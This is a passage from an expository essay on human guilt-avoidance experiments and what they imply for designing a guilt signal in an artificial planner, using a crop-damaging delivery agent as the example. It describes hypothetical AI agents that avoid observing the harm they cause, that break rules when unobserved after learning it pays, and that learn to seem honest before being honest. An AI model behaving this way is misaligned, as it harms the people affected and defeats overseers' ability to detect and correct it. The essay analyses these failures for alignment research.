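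### Evidence that expected feelings change how people see others

Cameron, Harris and Payne (2016), in *The Emotional Cost of Humanity*, tested whether people dehumanise others to spare themselves unpleasant feelings. The University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* (2016) describes the two experiments. In the first, 173 people read about a homeless man who needed help. Some read that he was homeless because of drug addiction, others because of an illness beyond his control. All expected to watch a video of him appealing for help, which the researchers warned would be intense and distressing.

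Participants expected helping the man with the addiction to be more exhausting, and they attributed fewer mental qualities to him, such as self-control and the ability to feel fear and pain. The expected exhaustion statistically accounted for part of this difference. But the two could have a common cause, since people who look down on addicts might both doubt their feelings and dread helping them.

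To address this problem, the researchers changed the expectation directly in a second experiment with 405 people. They told half the participants that empathising with the man would be inspiring and rewarding, and the other half that it would be exhausting. People attributed less of a mind to the man with the addiction only when they expected to be exhausted.

This experiment is the closest of these to what the delivery agent might do, because people's view of the man depended on a feeling they had not yet had. Cameron says this can happen to people who are not malicious or trying to excuse anything. But the participants had done the man no harm, and the experiment measured how they rated him, not how they treated him. *Experimental Evidence of Peer Gender Nonconformity Triggering Dehumanization in Children*, however, reviews research that links dehumanisation to more support for violence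 and less willingness to help.

Seeing less of a mind in others may even bring rewards. *The Florence Nightingale Effect* describes a survey of 78 Italian hospital and oncology staff. Those who attributed fewer distinctively human emotions to an imaginary patient tended to report being more effective and more engaged at work. A survey at one point in time can't show which came first. Still, the finding fits the view in *Empathy is hard work* that people weigh the costs of empathy against its rewards, much as a planner would.

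Suppressing concern may have another downside for people. Cameron and Payne (2012), in *The Cost of Callousness*, asked one group to hold back compassion, another to hold back distress, and a third to feel whatever came naturally. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Suppressing Feelings of Compassion Makes People Feel Less Moral*, everyone watched a slideshow of 15 images, including homeless people, crying babies and victims of war and famine. They then reported how important being moral was to them and whether people must always follow moral rules.

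People in the group that had suppressed compassion seemed to give up either their concern for being moral or their insistence on the rules. Those who still cared strongly about being moral were more willing to say that rules can be broken. The other two groups did not show this trade-off. Cameron and Payne attribute it to dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes. Because the researchers told people what to suppress, the experiment does not show how often people would choose to suppress compassion.

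This conflict could discourage an agent from suppressing its concern, if the agent foresaw it and wanted to avoid it. But an agent that resolved the conflict by relaxing its rules about crops would find the next field easier to cross. The conflict also arises only in an agent that cares about being moral. A machine with a guilt signal but no moral self-image could stop seeing the farmer as someone who matters and have no conflict to resolve afterwards.

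## Human experiments on avoiding guilt-provoking situations

Experimenters have measured how often people avoid situations that might make them feel guilty. In a typical experiment, participants can be generous at some cost, be selfish while seeing exactly what it does to someone else, or avoid whatever would make selfishness uncomfortable. Because few of these experiments measure guilt, the share who are generous is only a rough measure of compliance, and the share who avoid the discomfort is only a rough measure of preemption. Researchers mostly infer why participants avoid a situation by changing one detail of it and checking whether participants still avoid it.

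### Choosing not to know

*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) describes the best-known design, which Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007. One participant chooses between option A, which pays them $6, and option B, which pays them $5. The choice also determines whether an anonymous stranger gets $1 or $5. The game has two versions, and the chooser doesn't know which one they are playing.

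| Version | Option A (chooser, stranger) | Option B (chooser, stranger) |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | $6, $1 | $5, $5 |
| Interests agree | $6, $5 | $5, $1 |

The chooser can click a button, at no cost, to find out which version they are in. Someone who would give up $1 so that a stranger gets $4 more should click, because option B helps the stranger in one version and hurts them in the other. In the 2007 experiment, 44% of choosers never clicked. The delivery agent would be doing much the same if it could check without penalty whether a field was planted, but crossed without checking.

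Researchers call this willful ignorance and have found it many times since. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% avoided information about how their choice would affect others. People made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid this information than when they were given it.

The share of people who avoid the information overstates how much harm the avoidance causes. If all the extra selfishness came from avoiders, then about 16 of every 40 avoiders acted worse than they would have if informed, and the other 24 would have made the same choice anyway.

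Grossman and Hua found that the rate also varies between experiments, from 16% to 73% across 14 studies of the game, with a median of 44%. People avoid information less when it is cheaper to get or when being fair costs them less, and more when they have to decide quickly. Some people have even paid to stay ignorant. But several experiments, including some with Norwegian participants and some with donations, found no effect where one might expect it, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

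Some people avoid information so that they will behave better. Grossman and Hua cite two studies in which participants declined to learn the payoffs to commit themselves to the generous option. This is like a drinker taking the long way home to avoid a bar, and it isn't preemption by the full-information test. However, this behavior is rare, and small changes to the experiment often make it disappear.

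### Who behaves worse when they can avoid the facts

Most of these experiments compare one group that sees the facts with another that can avoid them. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) instead tested the same people under both conditions. They recruited 878 people online to make a series of choices over ten days. In one, participants divided money between themselves and a charity with all the payoffs visible. In another, the charity's payoff was hidden unless they chose to reveal it.

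| Payoffs visible | Charity's payoff hidden at first | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | Generous | 61% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 19% |
| Generous | Selfish | 17% |
| Selfish | Generous | 3% |

The 17% who were generous only when the payoffs were visible from the start most resemble the delivery agent that crosses the field with its cameras pointed at the sky. About three quarters of them left the charity's payoff hidden. The rest revealed it and were selfish anyway, so they must have had some other reason for choosing differently.

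In this experiment, for every person who behaved well only when they had to see the facts, more than three behaved well both times. The ratio might be lower elsewhere, because only 23% of participants left the charity's payoff hidden, fewer than in most such experiments, and the people who dropped out were less generous on average than those who stayed.

The experiment also included a questionnaire on how prone people were to guilt. Guilt-prone participants were no more likely than others to leave the charity's payoff hidden, though they should have been if guilt mainly taught people to avoid such information. They also made fewer selfish choices when they could keep the payoff hidden. People who were generous only when they saw the payoff scored lower on guilt-proneness than those who were always generous and higher than those who were always selfish.

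This is some of the most direct evidence about guilt in this research, and it favours compliance. But it is weak, because a questionnaire about guilt also measures how much someone cares about others, and people who care more have more reason to look. An agent could have a strong guilt signal without caring about others.

### Paying to leave

People can also avoid the person they might disappoint. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested this with the dictator game, in which one participant (the dictator) decides how to divide $10 with an anonymous stranger who has no say. Dictators knew that the stranger would then read the instructions and learn what had happened. After the dictators had decided, the experimenters unexpectedly offered to let them take $9 and leave, in which case the stranger would get nothing and never hear about the game.

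A third of dictators accepted this offer, even though both selfish and generous people should refuse it. Someone who cares only about money could refuse and keep all $10, and someone who cares about the stranger could refuse, keep $9 and give the stranger $1.

In a second version, the stranger would never learn about the game, whatever the dictator did. Any gift would arrive with a note calling it an additional payment for the day's work. Almost nobody paid to leave this version.

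| What the dictator did | Stranger would learn about the game | Stranger would never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Gave something and stayed | 26 of 61 | 13 of 24 |
| Gave nothing and stayed | 15 of 61 | 10 of 24 |
| Took $9 and left | 20 of 61 | 1 of 24 |

The dictators seem to have left to avoid the stranger's disappointment, since they left the private version less often. If they had left because they found it unpleasant to decide, or because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, they should have left both versions about equally often. Of the 43 dictators who had planned to give something, 17 abandoned the gift when they could leave quietly.

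Dana and colleagues suggest a formula for this motive, similar to the one for guilt in the trust game:

U = 10 − m − a × |e − m|

Here m is the gift, e is what the dictator thinks the stranger expects, and a measures how much the dictator minds falling short of that expectation. Suppose a dictator with an a of 0.5 thinks the stranger expects $5. Giving $5 is worth 5 to this dictator, and giving nothing is worth 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. Leaving is worth 9, because a stranger who doesn't know about the game doesn't expect a gift. A more sensitive dictator, with an a of 2, would give $5 if they had to stay, but would also prefer to leave.

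Under this formula, anyone who gives more than $1 only to meet expectations would do better to take the $9 and leave. Dictators who gave more than $1 and stayed therefore probably had another motive, such as concern for the stranger or reluctance to reverse their decision. In the private version, 13 of 24 dictators gave something even though the stranger could never thank or blame them.

The experiment is mainly relevant to the half of the guilt signal that responds to blame. A dictator who leaves the game still knows what the stranger has missed, but the stranger never finds out. A delivery agent whose guilt depended on complaints could avoid guilt in the same way, by making sure the farmer never learned whose van had crossed the field. But it is debatable whether keeping money from a stranger who never expected any is wrong. If it isn't, leaving the game avoids blame but isn't preemption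 as defined here.

### Avoiding a request

Outside the laboratory, people can avoid charity collectors. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier studied this in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2009), a working paper published as a journal article in 2012. They ran a door-to-door fundraising drive and left flyers on some households' doorknobs giving the time of the visit. This notice allowed people who enjoyed giving to arrange to be home, and people who disliked being asked to go out or ignore the bell.

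The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 10% to 25%. When it included a "Do Not Disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 30%, and most of the lost gifts were under $10. If the flyer also led some keen donors to stay home, these net figures understate how many households avoided the collector.

The researchers estimated that saying no to a collector felt as bad as losing $3.50 when the charity was local to the state and $1.40 when it was from elsewhere. This helps explain why small gifts disappeared. Someone who finds refusing as bad as losing $3.50 would rather give $3 than say no, but would prefer not to be asked at all. A warning lets them avoid the collector, so they neither give nor have to refuse. In a summary published by Oxford University Press (2012), the researchers concluded that the campaigns left households worse off on average and suggested letting people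 opt out.

James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman found a similar pattern among shoppers in a 2017 study. They placed Salvation Army collectors at the entrances to a supermarket. In some periods the collectors stood silently by their donation buckets, and in others they asked passers-by to give. Asking significantly increased donations, but it also led more shoppers to use another entrance. The researchers argued that being asked stirs empathy, which leads people to give, and that people who foresee this stay away.

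Dana and colleagues describe an older experiment, reported by the psychologist Samuel Gaertner in 1973. A Black caller phoned white liberals and conservatives, pretending to have dialled a wrong number with his last dime, and asked those who stayed on the line to call a tow truck for him. Liberals who heard the request were more likely than conservatives to help, but liberals were also more likely to hang up before he could make it. Measuring only responses to the request would therefore have overestimated how much more helpful the liberals were.

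Testers of the delivery agent would face the same problem. If they observed only the trips when it met a farmer, they might conclude that it treated farmers well, so they would also need to count the trips when it avoided meeting one.

Declining to answer the door is a weaker parallel to crossing the field. Few people think a household wrongs a charity by being out, and someone might avoid a collector to save time. Both field studies show that people foresee an uncomfortable request and avoid it, but they provide much less evidence about whether people do this to continue a wrong.

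### Escaping before and after sympathy starts

People who help someone in distress might do so only to end their own discomfort. The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues tested this in experiments published from 1981 onwards. Participants watched a young woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and react badly to them, and could then offer to take her place. Escape was difficult for some participants, who would have to keep watching if they refused, and easy for others, who had already seen all they had to and could leave.

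If people help only to relieve their own distress, they should help less when they can easily leave. Participants who felt little empathy for Elaine behaved this way. Those who felt more empathy, for example because they believed she shared their values and interests, helped at high rates even when they could easily leave. Batson took this as evidence that empathy produces a real concern for the other person's welfare.

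Anticipated guilt is an alternative explanation. Participants who left the room would still remember Elaine. A participant who expected to feel bad all evening about abandoning her would find escape less easy than the experimenters intended, and might help to avoid that feeling, in which case Elaine would still get the help. This suggests that what happens after the delivery agent drives away from the farm matters as much as what it sees there. If its guilt signal depends only on what the cameras show, the agent can end the penalty by driving away.

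The timing of the escape also matters. Batson's participants had already seen Elaine suffer when they got the chance to leave, whereas the shoppers could change entrances before anyone asked them for money. Zaki reviews evidence, including a study by Batson and two colleagues, that people avoid situations and cues that provoke empathy when feeling it would cost them money or upset them. So the same person might help once they feel sympathy, yet prefer to avoid feeling it. A planner that can foresee its own guilt could act before anything arouses it.

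In other experiments, people choose whether to feel for someone. Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht (2021), in *Caring is Costly*, repeatedly gave people the choice to feel compassion or avoid it, and people tended to avoid it. Participants also rated compassion as more mentally taxing than empathy or staying objective, and those who found it most taxing chose it least often.

Participants avoided compassion less when the other person was close to them, which fits the finding that guilt mostly protects close relationships. But in the last study, which used more immersive pleas for help, people were just as keen to escape when the alternative was to remain detached as when it was to feel compassion. Some may have wanted to avoid the task or the sad material rather than compassion in particular.

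Zaki's review also includes evidence that people become more willing to empathise, even when it is likely to be painful, if researchers persuade them that empathy can be developed. People who already believed this were also more willing. Avoidance therefore depends partly on what people believe about their emotions, as well as on how unpleasant those emotions are.

### Protecting a good opinion of oneself

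None of this explains why ignorance should feel better than knowingly being selfish. Someone who takes the $6 without clicking knows there is a good chance they have cost a stranger $4. *Self-image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) gives the most developed explanation, a model in which people care about what they can infer about themselves from their choices.

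*Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* describes self-image as if a person had two selves at different times. The later self remembers imperfectly why the earlier one acted, so it judges from what the earlier one did. Someone who saw that option A would hurt the stranger and took it anyway will have to conclude that they are selfish, while someone who never looked can think that they would have been generous if they had known.

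An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a population of 100 people contains three types:

- 30 committed people, who would pay a lot to spare the stranger the loss.
- 42 lukewarm people, who mind the stranger's loss as much as losing 20 cents of their own.
- 28 selfish people, who don't mind it at all.

Suppose also that everyone values being certain that they are a caring person (committed or lukewarm) at 90 cents, and values a 60% chance of being one at 60% of that, or 54 cents.

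In the first case, a lukewarm person has to see the facts and learns that their interests conflict with the stranger's. Option B gives them $5 and a clear conscience, which they value at 90 cents, for a total of $5.90. Option A gives them $6, but they subtract 20 cents for the stranger's loss and can't claim to be caring, so it is worth $5.80 to them. They choose option B, so 72 of the 100 people are generous when they have to see the facts.

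When the facts are hidden, the lukewarm person can look or not look. If they look, half the time interests agree and they get $6.90, and half the time interests conflict and they choose option B for $5.90, for an average of $6.40. If they don't look and take option A, they get $6, minus 10 cents for the one-in-two chance of hurting the stranger, plus the value of whatever they can still believe about themselves. The people who don't look are the 42 lukewarm and the 28 selfish, so there is a 60% chance that someone who didn't look is a caring person. That is worth 54 cents and brings the total to $6.44, which is more than they would get by looking, so they don't look.

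The selfish people don't look either, because ignorance lets them seem lukewarm, even to themselves. Only the 30 committed people out of 100 now look, because they would hate to hurt the stranger by mistake. The lukewarm people act selfishly whenever their interests conflict with the stranger's.

The model therefore predicts that people with moderate concern for others will be the ones who change their behaviour. The study by tho Pesch and colleagues supports this, since the participants who were generous only when they saw the facts scored in the middle on a separate measure of concern for others. A recent review, *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025), links the same concern for self-image to other behaviour, including avoiding decisions and remembering selectively.

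If the model is right, making selfishness look worse could backfire by giving people more reason to avoid learning the consequences of their choices. Vu suggests that strongly emphasizing the morality of a decision may encourage this willful ignorance, and recommends other methods, such as making the ethical option the default. Researchers still need to test this idea. It parallels the calculation in which a larger guilt penalty gave the delivery agent more to gain from finding better ways to look away.

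### How much avoidance self-image explains

Before attributing information avoidance to self-image, researchers need to know how often people would ignore the information if their image were not at stake. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, measured this with 6,421 participants. They kept the hidden-information game almost unchanged but gave the chooser's payoff to a second stranger. Choosers could no longer act selfishly, so they didn't need ignorance as an excuse.

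Across six studies, 62% to 73% of people avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 41% to 56% avoided it when it wasn't. By this measure, concern for one's image explained between 14% and 34% of the avoidance. An older method, which compares how many people avoid information with how many are selfish when informed, would have put that share at about half in most of the studies.

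In one of the six studies, the researchers removed other possible reasons for avoiding the information one at a time.

| Who gets the money | Can the two people's interests conflict? | How participants get the information | Share who avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chooser and a stranger | Yes | They can ask for it or skip it | 65% |
| Two strangers | Yes | They can ask for it or skip it | 52% |
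| Two strangers | No | They can ask for it or skip it | 45% |
| Two strangers | No | They must first say whether they want it | 20% |

Avoidance fell most when people had to say whether they wanted the information before choosing an option. In another study, which used the original game with the chooser's own money at stake, this change reduced avoidance from 65% to 21%. Much of what looks like motivated ignorance may therefore be haste, confusion or a reluctance to click.

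People might be less attentive when none of the money is theirs, so Exley and Kessler ran a version in which the chooser received both amounts. Even then, 55% of participants didn't find out which option would pay them more, and they can hardly have been avoiding guilt.

The 2026 experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When participants divided money between two charities, 20% left a payoff hidden, compared with 23% when their own money was at stake. Even when one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other, 13% didn't look. The researchers judged that only 21% of the decisions to stay ignorant in the selfish version clearly fitted the pattern of hiding from one's own selfishness, or about 5 in every 100 participants. In Exley and Kessler's studies, self-image accounted for between 9 and 21 in every 100.

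These estimates may miss some avoidance of guilt. Someone who divides money between two strangers can't be selfish, but can still feel guilty about the one who gets less. Exley and Kessler found that ignorance fell by 7 to 12 percentage points when they removed the conflict between the strangers' interests, and they suggest that some people dislike choosing between others. They also point out that image may matter more when other people are watching.

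The stranger loses the same $4 whether someone stays ignorant through inattention or to avoid guilt, but the remedy depends on the cause. A person who was merely inattentive will behave better when shown the facts and has no reason to resist, while someone avoiding guilt has a reason to look for another way to avoid it.

### What carries over to an artificial planner

We can't use the share of people who avoid information as the probability that a machine would do the same. People differ in how much they care, how easily they feel guilty and how closely they read instructions. A thousand copies of one delivery agent would share a value function, so they might all look at the information or all avoid it.

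The agent also wouldn't necessarily have a self-image to protect. Whether its guilt signal encourages ignorance depends on how the trigger detector treats harm that the agent suspects but hasn't confirmed.

Suppose the delivery agent comes to a field that is planted half the time, and can check whether it is planted without losing any reward. As before, crossing is worth 10, the road is worth 6 and the full guilt penalty is 8. If the agent checks, it crosses when the field is bare and takes the road when the field is planted, so it averages 8. If it crosses without checking, the result depends on the detector.

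| Penalty for crossing without checking | Value of not checking | Value of checking | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (half the full penalty, matching the odds) | 6 | 8 | Checks |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 0 (only confirmed harm counts) | 10 | 8 | Crosses without checking |

An agent whose guilt was proportional to the probability of harm would have good reason to look, since it could then cross bare fields without guilt. Not looking is better for the agent only if the detector assigns a guilt penalty below 2 to a 50% chance of harm. People seem to discount unconfirmed harm similarly, at least when it protects their opinion of themselves, but a machine would do so only if its detector were built to.

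The small sums in these experiments may matter less than one would expect. When Exley and Kessler multiplied the payoffs by ten, so that the chooser would earn $5 or $6, 73% of people still avoided the information. But people could gain at most $1 by being selfish, and the stranger only missed out on $4, so these experiments don't show what people would do if they could make a living by ruining crops.

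A bigger difference is that the delivery agent would repeat its choice many more times. Most participants chose once and learned nothing from it about whether ignorance was worthwhile. Those in the 2026 experiment made several choices over ten days and became less likely to avoid information over time, though they were never penalized for looking or rewarded for looking away. The agent would make the same trip hundreds of times and could learn from each one whether looking away was worthwhile.

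## Why guilt can change conduct instead

If the delivery agent could learn from hundreds of trips that looking away is rewarding, people should have learned this too, long ago. Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* that it is therefore puzzling that people so often keep attending to a suffering friend when looking away would end their own discomfort.

### Why anyone attends to a suffering friend

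Suppose seeing a friend in pain lowers your reward from 0 to -4. If Sympathy Reward were the only reward involved, relieving the pain would bring you back to 0, and so would looking away. Looking away usually takes less effort, so you would nearly always choose it. Helping can be the better choice only if it leaves you better off than you were before you noticed the pain.

Byrnes observes that people who relieve someone's suffering tend to end up feeling better than before. He attributes this to Approval Reward. Imagining yourself as an obviously compassionate person is pleasant because other people would admire that. If the pride is worth 3, helping leaves you at 3 minus the effort, while looking away still leaves you at 0.

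*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests that people admire compassion because they learn, from the school playground onwards, that compassionate friends are useful. If you tell such a friend about a problem, they will want to help. On this account, the widespread liking for compassionate people then turns into pride in being compassionate.

Pride also comes before a plan is finished. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons* that someone who saves for three months to buy a car is usually already enjoying the saving, by telling friends about the plan or imagining their approval. A delivery agent with something like pride could likewise get a reward while it was still on the longer road. Its guilt might not come until the farmer rang a week later, which is too late to influence a planner with a short horizon.

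Byrnes has other answers to his puzzle. Anxiety can keep a person's attention on a friend's trouble involuntarily. People also love their friends, and they may have a separate innate drive to think about and spend time with others. A machine would have none of this unless its designers built it in. Byrnes sees no need to build in love, but he suggests making it somewhat rewarding for a machine to pay attention to people.

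Approval is an imperfect remedy because it rewards the appearance of compassion. *Social drives 1* notes that someone who fails to solve a problem can still get credit by trying everything and then weeping on television. An agent that learned from such reactions might learn to look sorry rather than solve the problem.

### Penalties for what the agent believes

Pride gives a person a reason to look at suffering. Looking away also often fails to end the discomfort, for a different reason that Byrnes illustrates with a spider.

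Evolution could build a crude detector for a spider in plain view, but not for one hidden behind the sofa, because nothing reaching the senses indicates that the hidden spider is there. The two cases are connected only because the thought of a hidden spider shares many concepts with the sight of a visible one.

A brain's value function could use this resemblance, so a person who had learned to dread visible spiders would at first dread hidden ones too. But no penalty would follow while the spider was out of sight, so closing their eyes would bring relief and their dread of hidden spiders would fade, as the delivery agent's aversion did on its muddy trips.

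Alternatively, the brain could use the resemblance earlier, to trigger the penalty itself. Believing there is a spider behind the sofa would then trigger a real penalty, and closing one's eyes would bring no relief, so the brain would not learn to do it. Byrnes thinks the brain works this way for spiders and for sympathy, which is why people can be upset about a friend suffering far away.

Anyone designing a guilt signal faces the same choice. Suppose the delivery agent has learned an estimate of −8 for "crop ruined" and then, with no farmer around, ruins four crops that it knows about but can't see. The learning rate is again 0.5. The table gives the estimate for an unseen ruined crop under three designs.

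| Unseen ruined crops so far | Only visible damage is penalised | Believed damage is penalised, and the predictor always learns | Believed damage is penalised, and the predictor learns only when a person is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| 1 | −4 | −8 | −8 |
| 2 | −2 | −6 | −8 |
| 3 | −1 | −4 | −8 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −8 |

In the second column, the agent loses its aversion quickly because unseen damage carries no penalty. In the third, a learned predictor triggers the penalty when the agent thinks of the ruined crop. But each time the farmer is absent, the predictor registers an error and halves its output, so the penalty falls from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, and the aversion fades more slowly. In the last column, the predictor still triggers the penalty when the farmer is absent but doesn't learn from the absence, so the aversion lasts.

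### Harming aliens in secret

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues through a thought experiment that human compassion resembles the last column. An all-powerful being called Omega offers Byrnes a button. Pressing it will make a speck of dust mildly annoy an alien so far away that no signal could ever pass between them. In return, Omega will protect 100,000 people from HIV. Byrnes presses it. The bargain gets worse each day, until on the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. Byrnes refuses, even though nobody would ever know if he pressed it.

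Byrnes compares this with an AGI in a laboratory whose rewards depend only on what it visibly does. It breaks a small rule, nobody notices, and it gets what it wanted. After many such successes, it learns that breaking rules unobserved is a good idea, and it moves on to worse things. By the tenth day, Byrnes has also had a string of rewarding experiences with the button, so he asks why he hasn't learned the same lesson.

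Part of his answer is that pressing the button does have a consequence for him. Thinking about the aliens' suffering makes him feel bad, as surely as stubbing his toe would. The laboratory AGI gets no penalty unless someone catches it.

His theory also has to explain why the aliens set off his compassion, because the innate detectors respond to human faces, voices and touch, and the aliens might have no faces and talk by gurgling. He explains this with the selective learning in the last column. The predictor for other people trains only when those detectors fire, but it constantly scans his thoughts for anything that resembles a person, so it can respond even to faceless aliens.

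Pausing the learning has a drawback, which *Perils* connects with what the writer Scott Alexander calls trapped priors, expectations that no longer respond to evidence. If just the idea of a spider alarms someone, the alarm seems to confirm that spiders are dangerous, and thousands of harmless garden spiders may not correct that belief. The delivery agent could develop something similar. If a farmer once blamed it for hail damage, the thought of that farm might keep triggering a penalty that nothing corrected, and the agent would have one more subject to avoid.

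In July 2026 Byrnes took back part of this argument. He still stands by his description of the aliens, but he now thinks he was wrong to assume a general link between pausing updates and being kind. Paused updates by themselves produce phobias and an aversion to risk. He writes in *Notes on technical alignment* that the aliens are protected because the reward depends on the right thing, which is the belief that the aliens are happy.

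A guilt penalty that never faded could still be tied to the wrong thing, such as the sound of an angry farmer. The agent would then always try to avoid angry farmers, but ruining their crops would carry no penalty in itself. A penalty based on the agent's belief about the farmer's loss is harder to escape. If the agent can work out from a map where it has been, pointing its cameras at the sky does not help. But this penalty also gives the agent a reason to believe that the farmer is fine, so it is only as reliable as the agent's beliefs.

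The alien case is one man's confident guess about what he would do, and a reader of *Perils* suspected that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing the button.

### Experiments on expected guilt

Behavioural economists have tested whether people act better when they expect to feel guilty otherwise. They call this guilt aversion. Like the trust-game formula, they usually measure guilt by how far someone falls short of what another person expects.

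In *Promises and Partnership*, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) studied how guilt affects conduct, using a game for two anonymous players. The first player can end the game at once, giving each player $5. Otherwise, the second player decides whether to roll a die. If the second player doesn't roll, they get $14 and the first player gets nothing. If they roll, they get $10 and the first player gets $12, unless the die shows a one, in which case the first player gets nothing.

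The die gives the second player some cover, because a first player who ends up with nothing can't be sure whether to blame selfishness or bad luck. The delivery agent would have similar cover in a district with frequent hail.

Guilt aversion in this game can be written as

value of rolling = 10

value of not rolling = 14 − g × 10q

Here g measures how much the second player minds letting someone down, and q is the second player's estimate of the probability that the first player assigns to a roll. A roll pays the first player $10 on average, so the second player thinks the first player expects 10q dollars.

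Suppose the second player has a g of 0.6. If they think the first player puts the chance of a roll at 0.5, not rolling is worth 14 − 3 = 11 to them, so they keep the $14. If they have promised to roll and think the promise has raised the first player's estimate to 0.8, not rolling is worth only 14 − 4.8 = 9.2, so they roll.

Messages had roughly the effect the theory predicts. 44% of second players chose to roll when the players couldn't communicate. The share was 67% when second players could send a written message beforehand, which many used to promise to roll. Those who rolled also tended to believe that the first player expected them to.

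That last finding has another possible explanation. People often assume that others think as they do, so a person who already intends to roll may suppose that everyone expects a roll. The belief would then result from the decision rather than cause it.

Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues (2010) designed *Testing Guilt Aversion* to separate the two. They asked first players to guess how the second players would behave, and showed each guess to the matching second player before that player decided. First players didn't know their guesses would be shared, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Second players now knew what the other person expected, but the correlation between the guess and their generosity was close to zero.

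This is strong evidence against the formula, at least for strangers. It is weaker evidence against guilt in general, because a number from a stranger doesn't create an obligation the way a promise does. The result could even be reassuring about preemption. If guilt depended only on what the victim expected, people could escape it by persuading themselves that the victim expected little, as the trust-game player with the convenient belief did, but this wouldn't work for people who keep a promise because they made it.

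Brain imaging offers some support for the idea that expecting guilt affects the choice itself. In *Triangulating the Neural, Psychological, and Economic Bases of Guilt Aversion* (2011), Luke Chang, Alec Smith and colleagues scanned people while they decided how much money to return to a partner who had trusted them. When people returned as much as they thought the partner expected, several regions were more active, including the insula, which researchers often link to unpleasant feelings. When people returned less, regions associated with reward were more active. Participants later said how guilty they would have felt if they had returned less than they did, and those who expected more guilt had shown more insula activity when they matched expectations. But the insula is active in many tasks, and a scan can't show that the expected guilt caused the generosity.

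Other researchers compare people who differ in how easily they feel guilty. Taya Cohen, Abigail Panter and Nazlı Turan (2012) review this work in *Guilt Proneness and Moral Character*. In one of their research questions, people imagine that a shop assistant has given them too much change without noticing, and say how likely they would be to feel uncomfortable about keeping it. People who expect to feel bad about private wrongs like this make fewer unethical business decisions and behave more honestly in negotiations. June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez (2014), in *Two Faces of Shame*, followed 476 jail inmates and found that the more guilt-prone were less likely to reoffend in the year after their release.

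Proneness to shame did not have the same protective effect. Shame led some of the inmates to blame other people, and those inmates were more likely to reoffend. Sznycer's evolutionary explanation is that shame, unlike guilt, evolved to limit the damage when unflattering information gets out. Hiding the information serves that purpose well. The half of the agent's guilt signal that responds to blame is closer to shame in this sense, so it is likely to encourage more concealment than the half that responds to having wronged someone.

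If people mostly dealt with guilt by preempting it, those who feel it most should have become the best at avoiding it, and they should behave no better than anyone else. These studies found that they do behave better, as tho Pesch and colleagues did with hidden payoffs. Like that experiment, though, these studies can't rule out that guilt-prone people simply care more about others.

### How pride can rule out looking away

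A reader of *Perils* gave an example of how easily a planner can get around an ordinary dislike. Someone's quickest way to work runs through a passage that smells terrible. They could take another route or wear a mask that filters the air, and disliking the smell gives them no reason not to wear the mask. If guilt worked the same way, it would give a planner no reason not to point the cameras at the sky.

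Pride may be different, because it can make the plan itself unpleasant. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a man, Alex, who greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. He might even be certain of getting away with it. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan feels bad as soon as he thinks of it, even though the real Hugh would be impressed.

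Hugh can't read Alex's mind, but the part of Alex's brain that issues rewards can access his thoughts. *6 reasons* argues that this is why people mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends if their friends knew about them.

Suppose the delivery agent had something like Alex's pride, which gave it a reward of 1 for taking the road and a penalty of 3 for considering a plan that an admired person would find shabby. In the earlier calculation, taking the road was worth 6 and looking away was worth 9 − 8p, where p is the chance that guilt fires anyway. With pride, the road is worth 7 and looking away is worth 6 − 8p, which is less than 7 even if guilt never fires. A larger guilt penalty could never achieve this, because its effect shrinks with p. The penalty for a shabby plan doesn't depend on p, since the agent always has access to its own plans.

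Whether a plan triggers the penalty depends on how the agent thinks of it. "Raise the cameras so that I don't see the wheat" would trigger it, but "raise the cameras to check the weather" might not. Byrnes also grants that Alex might deceive Hugh anyway if he had strong enough reasons, since the imagined disapproval is one consideration among several.

Pride can also encourage preemption instead of preventing it, depending on which virtue the agent is proud of. In the experiments on willful ignorance, some people apparently declined to learn what their choice did to a stranger because they wanted to keep thinking well of themselves. A delivery agent that took pride in never harming anyone would have the same reason to keep its cameras off the field, while one that took pride in always checking would have a reason to look.

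Byrnes describes two ways people come to be proud of something, using the example of Bob, who becomes a wine connoisseur. Bob's friends and favourite celebrities may admire connoisseurs, so he takes up wine to be like them. Or Bob may start out loving wine, come to admire other people who love it, and then become proud of the trait he shares with them.

Byrnes is wary of relying on admiration alone to make a machine honest. A supervisor would sometimes approve of the machine when it had not been honest, so it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. He has more hope for a machine that innately disliked confusion and enjoyed working things out. It might come to admire people who find the truth and share it, and be proud of doing so itself. He explains his own scruples about honesty this way, though he is still unsure of the mechanism.

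A delivery agent with that kind of pride would want to know what had happened to the wheat and would tell the shop. This alone would not stop the agent from crossing the field, but the shop could then do something about it.

### Whether honesty survives power

This matters most for an agent that nobody can catch doing wrong. In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes presents the dispute as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist, and he partly agrees with both.

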